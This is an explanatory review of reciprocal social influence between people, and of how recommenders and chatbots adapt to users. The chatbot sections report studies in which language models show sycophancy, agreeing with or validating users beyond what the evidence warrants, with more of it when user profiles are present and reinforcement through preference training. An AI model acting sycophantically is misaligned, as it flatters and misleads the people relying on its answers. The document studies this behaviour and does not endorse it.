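# Reciprocal social influence and AI systems that adapt to their users

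## How people weigh advice, and three ways a machine can adapt to them

Social influence is the change in a person's judgement that comes from learning what someone else thinks. Two people often influence each other. Suppose Ana and Ben are packing for a flight and have no scales. Ana lifts the suitcase and guesses 18 kilograms, then Ben lifts it and guesses 22. After hearing each other's guesses, Ana changes hers to 19 and Ben changes his to 20. Ana sees that Ben moved further toward her guess than she moved toward his. She may take his guess about the next suitcase more seriously because he listened to her, even though listening did not make him better at guessing weights.

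Mahmoodi, Bahrami and Mehring (2018) found in *Reciprocity of social influence* that people do return influence in this way. Machines now adjust to people too. Recommender systems, which choose the posts, films or products a person sees, adjust to what that person clicks. Chatbots adjust to what users tell them, and their developers train them on what people say they like. The question is whether adapting to people gives a machine influence over them, and whether that makes their beliefs better or worse.

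Answering it takes a number for how far somebody moved. Researchers divide the movement by the distance there was to cover:

influence = (second estimate − first estimate) ÷ (adviser's estimate − first estimate)

Ana moved her estimate 1 kilogram toward Ben's, out of a gap of 4, so Ben's influence on her was 0.25. Ben moved his by 2 kilograms across the same gap, so Ana's influence on him was 0.5. A value of 0 means a person didn't move, and 1 means they fully adopted the other person's estimate. Psychologists also call this number the weight of advice. Mathematical models in which people repeatedly average their opinions use the same kind of weight.

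The measure has two weaknesses. Someone who moves away from the advice should get a negative score, but researchers typically record a zero. Bailey, Leon and colleagues (2022) note in *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* that this pushes the averages up. The ratio also becomes erratic when the two first estimates are nearly equal, because the divisor is then close to zero.

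### The most accurate way to combine two opinions

Suppose Ana cares only about getting the weight right. Her guesses scatter around the truth with a standard deviation (SD) of 2 kilograms and Ben's with an SD of 1. Neither of them guesses too high or too low on average, and their errors are unrelated. If she gives Ben's number the weight w and her own the weight 1 − w, the error variance of the combined guess is

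(1 − w)² × (her SD)² + w² × (his SD)²

This is smallest when

w = (her SD)² ÷ ((her SD)² + (his SD)²)

which comes to 4 ÷ (4 + 1) = 0.8. The rule weights each opinion by its reliability, meaning the inverse of its error variance. Ana should therefore move four fifths of the way, to 21.2 kilograms. Ben, using the same rule, should give her guess a weight of 0.2, and he lands on 21.2 as well. The combined guess has an SD of about 0.9, slightly better than Ben's alone. Perception researchers use this formula for the way people merge sight and sound, for instance in *Different types of uncertainty in multisensory perceptual decision making*.

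The formula uses only the two error variances, so whether Ben listened to Ana doesn't affect the result. He made his first guess before he heard hers, and nothing he did afterwards can change the error in that guess. Mahmoodi and colleagues make the general point that a person who wants only to be accurate should welcome reliable advice, whatever the adviser thinks of that person's own opinion.

If a partner's willingness to listen is a clue to his reliability, it seems to be a reason to take less advice from him rather than more. A partner who quickly drops his guess probably had little faith in it.

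Ben's second guess already includes Ana's opinion, so its errors are no longer unrelated to hers. If she treats it as a fresh opinion, she counts her own view twice. People risk the same mistake when they tell a chatbot what they think before asking for its answer.

### Why people move, and why they move too little

Psychologists distinguish informational influence, which is following others to be accurate, from normative influence, which is following them to keep to a social norm or maintain a relationship. Ana might move her estimate towards Ben's because she doubts her own judgement of the suitcase's weight, or because she doesn't want to start the holiday with an argument. As Mahmoodi, Nili and colleagues (2022) explain in *Distinct neurocomputational mechanisms support informational and socially normative conformity*, both motives can produce exactly the same movement.

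Even the textbook case of conformity could reflect either social pressure or a reasonable use of evidence. In Solomon Asch's line-matching experiments, actors posing as participants gave the same wrong answer about the length of a line, and many real participants went along. People rarely err on so easy a task, so agreement among several of them is strong evidence, and someone trying to be accurate might well give the same answer. *Social Prevalence Is Rationally Integrated in Belief Updating* makes this argument, treating other people's opinions as another cue, weighted by its reliability.

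One way to separate the motives is to fix the accuracy of the advice and measure any weight people give it beyond what that accuracy justifies. In Zhong, McKinlay and colleagues' *Drivers and influence of social conformity on decision making in human-AI teams* (2026), sixty people played an assistant physician choosing between two illnesses. They saw one symptom and up to three earlier diagnoses from human or AI clinicians. Each symptom or diagnosis was right two times in three, so each one favouring an illness doubled the odds of that illness. A symptom and one matching diagnosis made the illness 80% likely, and a second matching diagnosis made it 89% likely. The researchers counted any extra weight given to equally accurate advice as normative.

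On that measure, AI advisers had about as much informational influence as humans but less normative influence. However, the normative part is whatever influence is left after accounting for the informational part, so it would also include the effect of a participant believing that human doctors were more accurate than the stated 67%. When a second study varied the advisers' accuracy, the preference for humans disappeared.

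Whatever the motive, people usually move less than the accuracy rule recommends. Bailey and colleagues pooled 129 data sets with 17,296 participants and found an average influence of 0.39, against the 0.5 that is right for two equally good and independent estimates. How the adviser was described had the largest effect. People moved 48% of the way when the description suggested good advice, 37% when it was neutral and 32% when it suggested poor advice. The true average may be lower, since Bailey and colleagues also found signs that studies with low values had gone unpublished. Even 48% is too low when the adviser is better than the person advised, because a better adviser deserves more than half the weight.

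Underweighting advice does little harm between equals, where a weight of 0.39 instead of 0.5 makes the typical error only about 2% larger. It matters more when the adviser is better. If Ana gave Ben's guess a weight of 0.39 instead of 0.8, her combined guess would have an SD of about 1.3 kilograms, and she would do better to copy his.

Zonca, Giampino and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern with openly artificial advisers in *Adaptive yet suboptimal integration of advice in decision-making*. Their 89 participants judged which way a cloud of dots was moving, saw a program's answer and its confidence, and then judged again. The programs were on average as accurate as the participants, yet mean influence was 0.36 in the first experiment and 0.35 in the second.

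Participants fell furthest short of the accuracy they could have reached when they had the best adviser, whose accuracy the researchers set 20 percentage points above the participant's own. In the first experiment, its advice raised their accuracy by 16 points, but a statistical model that made the best use of the same information was another 12 points more accurate. In the second experiment, participants saw their own accuracy and the program's before they started, but they weighted the advice no better overall.

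That result counts against the simplest explanation, that people don't know how good their adviser is. *Algorithm-based advice taking and clinical judgement* lists two others: people stay anchored to their first number, and they know their own reasons but not the adviser's. Politeness and pride towards another person can't be the full explanation either, because no other person was involved here.

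### Yielding, sycophancy and personalisation

So far only the person has moved. Machines move as well, in three ways that people often run together.

Yielding means moving an answer towards the user's after hearing their view. Suppose Ana types her packing list into a chatbot, which estimates 22 kilograms. She replies that she took the boots out, and the chatbot lowers its estimate to 20. It was right to yield. Now suppose she says only that she has lifted the case and it feels like 18. This is also evidence, but weaker. If her guesses have an SD of 2 and the chatbot's have an SD of 1, the reliability rule gives her opinion a weight of 0.2, and the estimate should fall to 21.2.

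Sycophancy is agreement with users, or validation of them, beyond what the evidence warrants. If the chatbot lowers its answer by 3.5 kilograms, to 18.5, because of Ana's remark, when the remark warranted a drop of only 0.8, the other 2.7 kilograms are sycophancy. A chatbot can also be sycophantic without changing an earlier answer, for example if Ana begins by saying that she has packed brilliantly and it congratulates her even though her case is overweight.

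Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025) measure this distinction in *BASIL*. They ask a language model for a probability three times: with no opinion in the prompt, with an unnamed third party's opinion, and with the same opinion presented as the user's own. The third-party prompt shows how far the model shifts when it treats the opinion as evidence, so any further shift when the user holds that opinion is a sign of sycophancy. They also compare the model's final probability with the one Bayes' rule gives from the model's other stated probabilities. Sycophancy usually widened the gap between the two when a model already reacted too strongly to evidence, but could narrow it by accident when a model reacted too weakly.

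*Pander Score* (2026) uses a blunter measure, defining deference as the slope relating the confidence a model expresses in a claim to the confidence the user's message implies. A slope of zero means that the user's stance makes no difference. But the slope captures all movement with the user, so calling it sycophancy also requires assuming that the user's stance carried no information.

The difference matters because a chatbot can avoid sycophancy by being stubborn. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, gave models multiple-choice questions together with a suggestion that contradicted the model's own answer. The suggestion was correct on half the questions. Claude Opus 5 adopted the suggestion 21% of the time when it came from the user and 27% of the time when it came from a source with better credentials. For Claude Sonnet 5, the figures were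 78% and 98%. Opus deferred to users far less often, but it was ignoring good corrections along with bad ones. Prompts meant to reduce sycophancy also made models less likely to adopt suggestions from reliable sources.

Personalisation means fitting a system's output to stored or inferred information about a user, whether or not the output agrees with that user. If the chatbot has a record of Ana's airline and its 20-kilogram limit, it can give her a personalised answer that contradicts her, by warning her that the case is too heavy. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025) makes the same point about politics, where a model can recognise a user's views and still bring in other perspectives.

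Personalisation and sycophancy tend to occur together. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models by placing a one-paragraph profile of an invented user directly before that user's message. Replies that agreed when they should have corrected or qualified what the user said became 6.97 percentage points more common. Every model showed an increase, from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of somebody else made little difference, so the mere presence of a profile did not cause the increase.

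Perhaps for this reason, researchers use the terms inconsistently. *Alignment Without Understanding* (Du, Xie and colleagues, 2025) treats personalisation as a dimension of sycophancy. *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, 2025) reviews the ways of measuring sycophancy and concludes that researchers have trouble distinguishing it from related concepts. Keeping the terms separate is useful because a finding that people like a personalised chatbot doesn't show that they like a flattering one.

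### Learning from clicks and from ratings

A recommender learns from behaviour. Each time it shows a person something, it logs whether they clicked, bought, watched for two minutes, or did nothing. A statistical model learns from millions of these records to predict how likely a person is to click an item, using that person's past clicks and those of people with similar histories. If the model puts the chance at 10% for one story and 4% for another, the system will generally show the first. The response is then logged and shifts later predictions. In this closed loop, the user's reactions affect what the system shows, which in turn influences the user. The system does not need to represent what the person believes or whether the story is true. It also learns little about stories it never shows, so designers often mix in a few with lower predicted chances of a click.

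A chatbot learns from people's judgements. It begins as a language model that developers have trained to predict the next word in a huge body of text. People then compare two replies to the same message and pick the better one. A second program, the reward model, learns from these picks to predict which replies people will prefer. The chatbot then produces replies, the reward model scores them, and a training algorithm adjusts the chatbot to make high-scoring replies more likely. The raters are usually other people, so Ana's chatbot may have learned nothing from her before. It can still yield to her within a conversation because her words are part of the text it responds to.

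If raters like agreement, this process should produce it, and Shapira and colleagues cite research that explains sycophancy this way. The ratings give this explanation only modest support. Bhattacharjee and colleagues measured how often raters preferred the more agreeable reply, minus how often they preferred the less agreeable one. The margin was 10.6 points in a data set where paid workers chose the more helpful reply, 8.6 on Chatbot Arena, a public site where users vote between models, and 1.5 in a data set from five countries designed to capture diverse values. Ties were the most common outcome in all three, and the margin was often largest where the user was right.

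There were exceptions. When users made invalid claims about moral or personal matters, Chatbot Arena voters favoured the more agreeable reply by 23.4 points, while the five-country raters leaned slightly against it. Ratings evidently depend a good deal on who gives them and what those people think they are rating.

A small lean may also grow in training. The same team trained a small model on scores from an AI judge, whose grading instructions stressed either a value such as supportiveness or its opposite. The gap between the two versions in how often they agreed inappropriately grew from 0.34 points after 10 training steps to 2.95 after 1,000. The researchers deliberately chose values that an AI judge was likely to confuse with agreement, so the size of the gap is less informative than the fact that it grew.

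## People follow partners who have followed them: the dot-location experiments

In everyday life, it is hard to tell whether Ana takes Ben's guesses more seriously because he listens to hers, since he may also be good at guessing weights or good company. In 2018, Mahmoodi and colleagues avoided this problem by using a computer program to produce all of the partner's answers. They could then hold the partner's accuracy constant and change only how far his answers moved towards the participant's.

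### The task and the made-up partners

Eighty students at the University of Freiburg took part in three experiments. Each student watched 91 small blurred dots flash on a screen, one after another. The first dot stayed for 30 milliseconds and the others for 15 each, so the sequence took about 1.4 seconds. The student then clicked where they thought the first dot had appeared and rated their confidence from 1 to 6.

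The task is difficult. When Mahmoodi and colleagues ran it again in 2022, participants missed by about 57 degrees on average, compared with the 90 degrees expected from random guessing. They were unsure enough to have good reason to consider someone else's answer.

After the confidence rating, the partner's estimate of the same dot appeared. On odd-numbered trials the student then watched the partner revise, and on even-numbered trials the student revised. All the estimates then stayed on the screen for three seconds, but the students never found out where the first dot had really been.

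A student's revised estimate had to be their own first estimate, their partner's, or a point between the two. This rule kept influence between 0 and 1 and let the researchers attribute any change to the partner's answer rather than to second thoughts.

The program drew the partner's first estimate at random from a bell-shaped distribution centred on the right answer, with a spread based on the errors of ten pilot participants. It used the same distribution whether or not the partner later listened. But when a student reported a confidence of 5 or 6, the program placed the partner's estimate within 20 degrees of the student's own, because the researchers feared that students would judge their partners mainly on the few trials where they felt sure.

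The partner's revisions came from a second set of random draws. A susceptible partner moved at least 70% of the way to the student's estimate on half of his turns, between 30% and 70% on a fifth of them, and less than 30% on the rest. His average shift was about 55% in the first experiment and 50% in the other two. The unsusceptible partner's average shift was 30% in the first experiment and 7% in the others.

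The students in the first experiment moved 0.36 of the way themselves, so their "unsusceptible" partner, at 0.3, listened almost as much as they did. Only the later experiments had a partner who really ignored people.

### Three partners, then one partner who changes

In Experiment 1, the researchers told 20 students that they would work over the internet with three people in other rooms. Each partner had a different colour on the screen, and each student did five blocks of 30 trials with each partner. One partner was susceptible and one was not. The third, the baseline partner, never revised, so students couldn't find out whether he would have listened.

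Students gave more weight to the susceptible partner than to the unsusceptible one (p = 0.002, so a gap this large would be rare if the partners' behaviour made no difference). They also gave him more weight than the baseline partner (p = 0.03). The weights they gave the unsusceptible and baseline partners didn't differ clearly (p = 0.26).

These figures come from 17 of the 20 students. Mahmoodi and colleagues excluded two who had placed their revisions outside the permitted range and one who hadn't noticed that there were three different partners. Both differences remained when the analysis included all 20 students.

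Experiment 2A used 30 new students and a single partner, whom the researchers described as a person of the student's own gender. For half of the students, the partner listened to them for five blocks, changed gradually during a sixth, and ignored them for the last five. For the other half, the order was reversed. The students adjusted as the partner changed. Reciprocity, meaning influence when the partner listened minus influence when the partner ignored them, averaged 0.05 among students whose partner listened first and 0.08 among those whose partner ignored them first. The difference could easily be due to chance.

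Mean influence in this experiment was 0.34, so the effect is roughly a fifth of the usual movement. If the partner's dot was 60 degrees away, a typical student moved about 22 degrees towards it when the partner had been following the student, and about 18 when he hadn't. The partner's movement towards the student changed far more, from 0.07 to 0.5 of the distance, so students returned about 15% of the change. The effect's standard deviation across students was about as large as its mean, so a fair number of them must have shown no reciprocity or the reverse.

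In Experiment 2B, another 30 students did the same task with the same program, but the researchers told them their partner was a computer. Reciprocity disappeared, and most students took slightly more from the computer when it ignored them, though that could be chance (p = 0.11). Finding an effect in one group and not in another doesn't prove that the groups differ, so the researchers also compared them directly. Reciprocity was reliably higher among students who thought their partner was human (p = 0.003). The difference was weaker but still significant when the researchers excluded high-confidence trials.

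The computer also had more influence overall, averaging 0.42 against 0.34 for the human partner. Listening did not increase the computer's influence, but its average was still higher than the human partner's when listening, which was about 0.37 in Experiment 2A. The students did not think the computer was better at the task, since their ratings of the partner's performance did not differ between the two experiments.

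### The same people with human and computer partners

Experiments 2A and 2B used different students, which might explain some of the contrast between their results. The 2022 study by Mahmoodi and colleagues removed this problem by giving each of its 60 participants both kinds of partner. Participants arrived in threes, met briefly and had their photographs taken. Each then did four blocks of 30 trials, two with computers and two supposedly with the people they had just met. One supposed human and one computer took the participant's answers into account, and the other two mostly didn't. The program again controlled all four partners.

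Participants were again influenced more by the human who had followed them than by the one who hadn't (p = 0.003). Whether the computer had followed them made no difference to its influence.

Because each block had a different partner, the researchers could also see how the effect developed. On the early trials, participants treated both human partners alike. By the end of the block, they had moved closer to the one who listened and further from the one who didn't, and both changes were significant. Participants seem to have responded mainly to the partner's latest turn, since how far he moved on it predicted how far they moved next, and his behaviour on earlier turns did not reliably improve the prediction.

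Confidence mattered too. The researchers fitted a regression in which the participant's movement depended on their confidence, on how far the partner had just moved, and on the product of the two. With a human partner, the effect of his last move works out as

0.17 − 0.21 × confidence

where confidence runs from 1/6 for the lowest rating to 1 for the highest. At the lowest rating, a partner who had just moved all the way to the participant's answer got about 0.135 more influence on the next turn than one who hadn't moved at all. At the highest rating the figure is −0.04, which is close to nothing. People returned influence when they were unsure anyway and stopped when they felt they knew the answer. The program did place the partner's answer closer to theirs on high-confidence trials, so those trials also offered less to disagree about.

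### Why accuracy is a poor explanation

Mahmoodi and colleagues checked whether students thought the listening partner was better at the task, since someone who keeps coming round to your view can seem to have good judgement. Students rated everyone's performance from 1 to 10, and they rated the partners about equally. In Experiments 2A and 2B combined, they gave the partner 6.6 when he listened and 6.8 when he didn't, a difference well within chance.

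Students did rate their own performance as worse when the partner ignored them, although their accuracy was the same in the experiments that measured it. This makes the accuracy explanation harder to defend, because under the reliability rule, people should give a partner more weight as their own errors grow.

A student who thinks that she and her partner are equally accurate should give his answer a weight of 0.5. Suppose he ignores her for a while and she decides that her own errors are 20% larger than she had thought. She would then estimate her error variance at 1.44 times his, so his weight should rise to 1.44 ÷ 2.44, or 0.59. Someone who only wants the right answer, and who trusts her own judgment less when she is ignored, should therefore give more weight to a partner who ignores her, but the students gave such a partner less.

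The 2022 ratings fit the same argument. Participants rated themselves below the unsusceptible human partner and about level with the susceptible one, but they followed the susceptible one more.

When students faced a computer, their tendency to follow the accuracy rule was not significant. Mahmoodi and colleagues therefore overstate the result when they write that students did follow the rule. Elsewhere in the same discussion, they describe influence in the two computer conditions as identical.

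However, the ratings are weaker evidence than the argument based on them needs. Only a few dozen students rated the partners, giving each a single score out of ten, so the ratings could easily miss a modest difference in how good the students thought the partners were. *Trust is a two-way street* (Haran and Weisel, 2025) did find such a difference, with a much larger sample of 1,599 people over five studies.

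The advisers in these studies showed goodwill by giving money rather than by taking advice. An adviser had ten points and could give a participant all of them or only one, knowing that the points would triple and that the participant could send some back. Participants then made estimates with that adviser's help. In one study, they judged which of two colours filled more of a grid. When the adviser disagreed with them, they switched to the adviser's answer 62.5% of the time if the adviser had given them all ten points, and 37.6% if the adviser had given only one.

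Participants also thought that generous advisers were more accurate. Across three of the studies, they credited a generous adviser with about one more correct answer in eight rounds. They had no good grounds for this, because the advisers had made their choice without knowing anything about the participant. This belief explained only part of the effect. Among participants who rated their advisers as equally accurate, those with a generous adviser still gave the advice more weight.

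So a weaker version of the accuracy explanation is still possible, in which people try to be accurate but misjudge how good a friendly adviser is. This could also explain some of the reciprocity among the Freiburg students, although their ratings provide no evidence of it.

### Norms, lasting influence, punishment, status and liking

If accuracy isn't the main reason, something social probably is. Mahmoodi and colleagues favour a norm of reciprocity. People return favours and slights in most areas of life, and taking someone's advice may count as a favour. The norm explains why reciprocity vanished with the computer, since nobody expects a computer to observe social norms. It also explains why participants in 2022 both rewarded the partner who listened and pulled away from the one who didn't. But this explanation comes close to restating the finding. It would be more useful if it predicted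 when people return influence. The confidence result is a start, because it suggests people follow the norm mainly when they have little to lose by doing so.

Another possibility is that students wanted to keep the influence they had. If Ben listens to Ana, she may listen back so that he continues. Mahmoodi and colleagues point to research suggesting that people value having influence for its own sake. But someone who cares about influence has the most to gain from a partner who isn't listening yet, so Ana might try to win over a partner who ignores her, and the students did the opposite. The data don't rule the idea out, though, because she might also conclude that she can't influence him. A clean test would hide the student's revisions from the partner, since she would have no strategic reason to return a favour he will never know about.

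If people punish unsusceptible partners, they should give them less weight than a partner they know nothing about. Experiment 1 allowed this comparison through its baseline partner and found no clear difference. This is only weak evidence against punishment, because the unsusceptible partner still moved 0.3 of the way toward the student's estimate, which gave students little reason to punish it. The conditions also differed in another way, since students with the baseline partner revised on every trial and never had to watch the partner revise. The 2022 data fit the punishment idea better, as participants gradually gave less weight to the human who ignored them, but the data can't show whether they meant to punish him or had lost interest in him.

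Status is another possible explanation for why students drifted away from a partner who never budged. Such a partner may seem to be claiming that he knows better, and ignoring him is a way to refuse the lower rank. People don't compete for rank with a computer, so this explanation also fits Experiment 2B. But it doesn't easily explain why students in Experiment 1 gave a compliant partner more weight than a neutral one, since a student competing for rank has no obvious reason to do so.

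A drop in self-confidence can't be enough to produce reciprocity. Students lowered their ratings of their own performance by about as much when a computer ignored them as when a person did, but they didn't retaliate against the computer. This is a problem for the related idea that being ignored hurts and that people protect their self-esteem by ignoring the other person back.

Liking doesn't seem to be the main reason the susceptible partner had more influence. In Experiment 1, students rated him 7.6 out of 10 for likeability and the unsusceptible partner 5.9, and people may simply agree with those they like. But the baseline partner scored 7.5 and still had less influence than the susceptible one. When Mahmoodi and colleagues put liking into a statistical model together with the type of partner, liking did not predict influence, although with 17 students the model could have missed a small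 contribution.

A general good impression of the adviser may still play a part. In one of Haran and Weisel's studies, some participants watched the adviser trust or distrust somebody else, and the trusting advisers had more influence. Returning a favour can't explain that, because these participants hadn't received one. Participants who got the points from one person and the advice from another showed no clear effect, so being in a good mood after someone's kindness wasn't enough.

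Brain scans of 20 of the participants in the 2022 study suggest that people treated the human partner's behaviour as social information. Activity in two regions associated with thinking about other people's minds, the temporoparietal junction and the dorsomedial prefrontal cortex, varied with how far a human partner had just moved towards the participant. But all five explanations are social, so the scans can't distinguish between them. A search of the whole brain also found no region that reliably tracked this influence.

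The reciprocity norm explains the most results with the fewest added assumptions. Among the rival explanations, the wish to keep influence is the hardest to rule out with these experiments.

### Does returning influence make people less accurate?

Mahmoodi and colleagues write that people may be willing to give up some accuracy to reciprocate. Any such loss was too small to see in these experiments. In Experiment 1, the students' final answers were about equally accurate with all three partners.

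If student and partner are equally good, the best weight to give the partner's answer is 0.5, and the students gave every partner less than that. Raising the weight from 0.34 to 0.37 for a partner who listens brings them closer to the best weight, and lowering it to 0.31 for one who doesn't takes them further away. By a rough calculation, the gain and the loss nearly cancel, and the typical error would be about 0.2% larger than if they had used 0.34 throughout.

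Reciprocity can reduce accuracy more when advisers differ in quality. Haran and Weisel tested this by showing participants ten numbers from a set of 100 and asking them to estimate the average of the set. The right weight for an adviser's advice was 0.72 if the adviser had seen 20 numbers and 0.31 if the adviser had seen five. An adviser's earlier generosity raised the weight participants gave the advice by a similar amount in both cases. This moved participants closer to the right weight for well-informed advisers, whose advice they were underweighting, but well past it for poorly informed ones.

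An adviser's goodwill therefore increases his influence whether or not his advice is good. This helps people when he knows more than they do, because they usually give advice too little weight, but it misleads them when he knows less.

### How far the result reaches

The participants were about 25 years old on average, and the 2018 experiments drew only on students at one German university. The effect also appears in ten-year-olds, who return influence to an adult partner, according to *I'm not a little kid anymore! Reciprocal social influence in child–adult interaction*. Other researchers have adapted the task for groups of three, in *Dynamic modulation of social influence by indirect reciprocity*, and for a robot, in *The role of reciprocity in human-robot social influence*. The 2022 repeat is the closest to the original, but largely the same team ran it, using the same program.

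Guessing the position of a dot is also very different from changing one's mind about something important. Nobody has an opinion about the dot beforehand or can give reasons for a guess, and being wrong has no consequences beyond the experiment. Students did believe that their pay depended on the accuracy of both estimates, because the researchers told them so, but everyone got the same amount in the end.

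Older research on persuasion suggests that the pattern extends beyond dot-location tasks. *Attitudes in an interpersonal context*, a review of how people change each other's attitudes, describes a very similar finding. People who acknowledged that their partner had persuaded them were then more likely to persuade that partner, and when people began by resisting, their partners resisted in return. Mahmoodi and colleagues, however, wrote in 2018 that they knew of no earlier study of reciprocity in social influence.

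The rule about where students could place their second estimate also limits the result. A student who was annoyed with her partner could refuse to move, but she couldn't move away from him, so the experiments can't detect spite that would have scored below zero. If she was merely unsure and clicked somewhere else within the permitted range, that counted as influence. Such clicks would raise the average for every partner, but they wouldn't by themselves create a difference between partners.

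The deception seems to have worked, since all the students in the human conditions said afterwards that they had believed their partners were real. Its drawback was that the partner's willingness to listen was scripted, so it did not depend on what the student did with her revisions. Two real people would each react to the other. If Ana gives Ben a little more weight because he listened, he may listen a little more next time, and a difference of 0.06 could grow over many exchanges or fade away.

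## Returned influence in groups of three and in children

With only two people, it is hard to tell whether Ana listens to Ben to repay him for listening to her or to keep him listening. A third person helps separate these motives, because Ana can then listen to someone other than the person who listens to her.

Suppose Ana, Ben and Carla are guessing the weights of suitcases, and Ben often moves his guesses towards Ana's. If Ana then lets Carla's guesses influence her more than she otherwise would, this is indirect reciprocity. Ana may do this because she feels well treated by Ben and passes the treatment on, which researchers call upstream reciprocity. Or she may be thinking of her reputation, since Ben may listen to her more if he sees that she takes Carla seriously. Ben's response would be downstream reciprocity, which means treating someone well because of how that person has treated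 others.

People do ordinary favours for those who have helped others, and they also pass on kindness they have received. Van Apeldoorn and Schram (2016), in *Indirect Reciprocity; A Field Experiment*, created new profiles on a website whose members provide free services to each other. The profiles differed only in what each supposed member had done for others, and members more often granted requests from those with a record of helping. Passing kindness on seems to be less stable. Horita, Takezawa and colleagues (2016), in *Transient nature of cooperation by pay-it-forward reciprocity*, note that in theory it can't sustain cooperation by itself, and they found that it didn't last in large laboratory groups.

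### One partner listens and another gains influence

Joshua Zonca, Anna Folsø and Alessandra Sciutti looked for the same thing with opinions in *Dynamic modulation of social influence by indirect reciprocity* (2021). Their 36 participants watched two red discs flash one after the other on a horizontal line, then tried to touch the line as far beyond the second disc as the second was from the first. Participants believed two other people were doing the task in neighbouring rooms, but a program produced both partners' answers.

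For the first 66 trials, participants worked with a partner whose answers appeared in blue, and they could revise their own estimates after seeing his. Then a yellow partner joined, and participants alternated between watching the yellow partner revise and revising their own estimates after seeing the blue partner's. The blue partner never revised his estimates.

The yellow partner moved an average of 64% of the way towards the participant's estimates in one long block and 18% in another. Half of the participants had the 64% block first. Everyone believed that all three people could see every estimate and revision.

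The blue partner behaved the same way throughout, but his influence was 0.29 when the yellow partner was listening to the participant and 0.26 when the yellow partner wasn't (p = 0.009). This effect is small. Participants passed on about 6% of the change in how much the yellow partner listened, whereas the Freiburg students returned about 15% to a partner who listened to them directly.

Participants rated the blue partner's accuracy at 5.94 out of 10 in both blocks, so they didn't think he had become more accurate. They rated their own accuracy slightly higher when the yellow partner listened, at 6.78 against 6.5. As in Freiburg, they took more advice when they felt surer of themselves, though under the reliability rule they should have taken less.

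Zonca, Folsø and Sciutti describe this as a distortion that keeps people from being as accurate as they could be. Returned influence is a poor reason for trusting someone, but here it probably helped. The blue partner's typical error was 10% of the length, and the participants' was 22%. The reliability rule would give him a weight of about 0.8, but in the opening trials participants gave him 0.22 and rated themselves as more accurate than he was. By a rough calculation, raising his weight from 0.26 to 0.29 would make their typical error about 4% smaller.

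Another 36 people did the same tasks knowing that computer programs produced all the other answers. The blue program's influence was 0.31 when the yellow program listened and 0.33 when it didn't, a difference that could be chance (p = 0.088). In a rough comparison based on the published figures, the effect of being listened to was clearly larger among people who believed their partners were real (p ≈ 0.004).

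The computer group also behaved more like people trying to be accurate. The more accurate they thought the blue program was, the more weight they gave it, with a correlation of 0.58. The correlation was only 0.11 among people who thought the blue partner was human.

### When there is nothing more to gain from listening

To test whether people listen in order to keep their own influence, Zonca, Folsø and Sciutti added a final block with a different order of turns. Participants learned at the start of the block that they would watch the yellow partner revise 11 times in a row, then make 11 revisions of their own with the blue partner, and then be finished.

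The yellow partner would still see those last revisions but could no longer take the participant's advice. Participants who had been listening to the blue partner to impress the yellow one could now stop, but those who were simply passing on good treatment had no such reason to change.

The blue partner's influence fell by about 0.03 from the previous block (p = 0.012). Similarly, in games where two players can repeatedly cooperate or cheat each other, cooperation drops sharply when the players know the game is about to end. The researchers conclude that people had been giving some of the weight for the sake of their reputation, hoping the yellow partner would listen to them later.

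That is a reasonable reading, but the evidence for it is weaker than the evidence for indirect reciprocity itself. The comparison pools participants whose yellow partner had just been listening with those whose yellow partner had not. It therefore shows that people listened less at the end, but not whether they reciprocated less. A person might listen in order to look open-minded in front of everybody, whether or not anyone had listened to them.

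People may also have been tired after more than 200 trials. Because the turns no longer alternated, the yellow partner's last revision was up to 11 turns old when the participant decided. If people respond mainly to what a partner has just done, as Mahmoodi and colleagues found in 2022, his behaviour would have mattered less anyway.

The computer group went through the same change of order, and its fall was only 0.009, well within chance. But the difference between that and the other group's fall of 0.028 could also easily be due to chance (p ≈ 0.25, again by a rough calculation), so tiredness or the new order could still explain part of the larger fall.

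Even if reputation explains the effect, people may also pass on good treatment, and the researchers expect that both motives are at work. They suggest separating the two in the same way as for pairs, by hiding participants' revisions from the partners.

### Children of six, eight and ten

If returning influence is a social norm, people have to learn it, and young children should do it less. In *I'm not a little kid anymore! Reciprocal social influence in child–adult interaction*, the same three researchers tested this with 65 children at a primary school in Genoa. They analysed the answers of 62, after excluding three six-year-olds who often touched the wrong side of the screen.

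Each child sat beside a 43-year-old woman and did a simpler version of the length task on a tablet. She pretended to answer with a mouse behind a partition, while a program produced her estimates. The person whose turn it was had to pick one of the two estimates as the closer one, rather than choose a point between them. The woman decided five times, then the child five times, and so on. In one half of the experiment she picked the child's answer on 90% of her turns, and in the other half on 10%.

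Ten-year-olds chose her answer more often when she had been choosing theirs (p = 0.004). Neither the eight-year-olds (p = 0.24) nor the six-year-olds (p = 0.49) showed a clear effect, though the estimates for both groups were also in the direction of reciprocity. Across the whole sample, reciprocity grew by about 4 percentage points for each year of age. The study had about 20 children in each group and only ten choices per child in each half, so it could easily have missed a small effect, and its results don't show that reciprocity begins at ten.

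Older children also took more advice in general. Six-year-olds chose the adult's answer 27% of the time, eight-year-olds 36% and ten-year-olds about half. Her answers were more accurate than the children's at every age, so the youngest lost the most accuracy by ignoring her. Six-year-olds still rated themselves about 2.5 points out of ten better than her, while ten-year-olds rated her 1.2 points better than themselves.

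The researchers suggest that children learn the norm late because it is harder to understand than a norm such as helping. A child has to see that an adult who picks the child's answer may be showing trust or trying to please, and isn't necessarily unsure of her own. But the younger children may simply have paid little attention to the adult's answers, and so to whether she listened to theirs. Only the ten-year-olds took her advice less often when her estimate was far from their own.

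Children do respond to being copied well before the age of ten. In *Children selectively trust individuals who have imitated them* (Over, Carpenter and colleagues, 2013), five- and six-year-olds met one adult who made the same choices as they did and another who chose differently. When the two adults later disagreed about what a new word meant, the children more often believed the one who had copied them. Unlike the children in Genoa, they did not have to give up an answer of their own. Young children may therefore trust someone who agrees with them long before they will give up their own judgement in return.

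Research on favours gives better evidence that children learn to reciprocate. *Paying Back People Who Harmed Us but Not People Who Helped Us* reports five experiments with 330 children aged four to eight. The children retaliated against the person who had harmed them. When someone helped them, they were kind to people in general, even though they remembered who the helper was. Children therefore seem to pass kindness on before they start returning it to the helper. They did not think the norm of returning favours applied to them until about age seven, but a short training in the norm made younger children return favours more. The training result supports learning more directly than a difference between age groups does, because older children differ from younger ones in many other ways.

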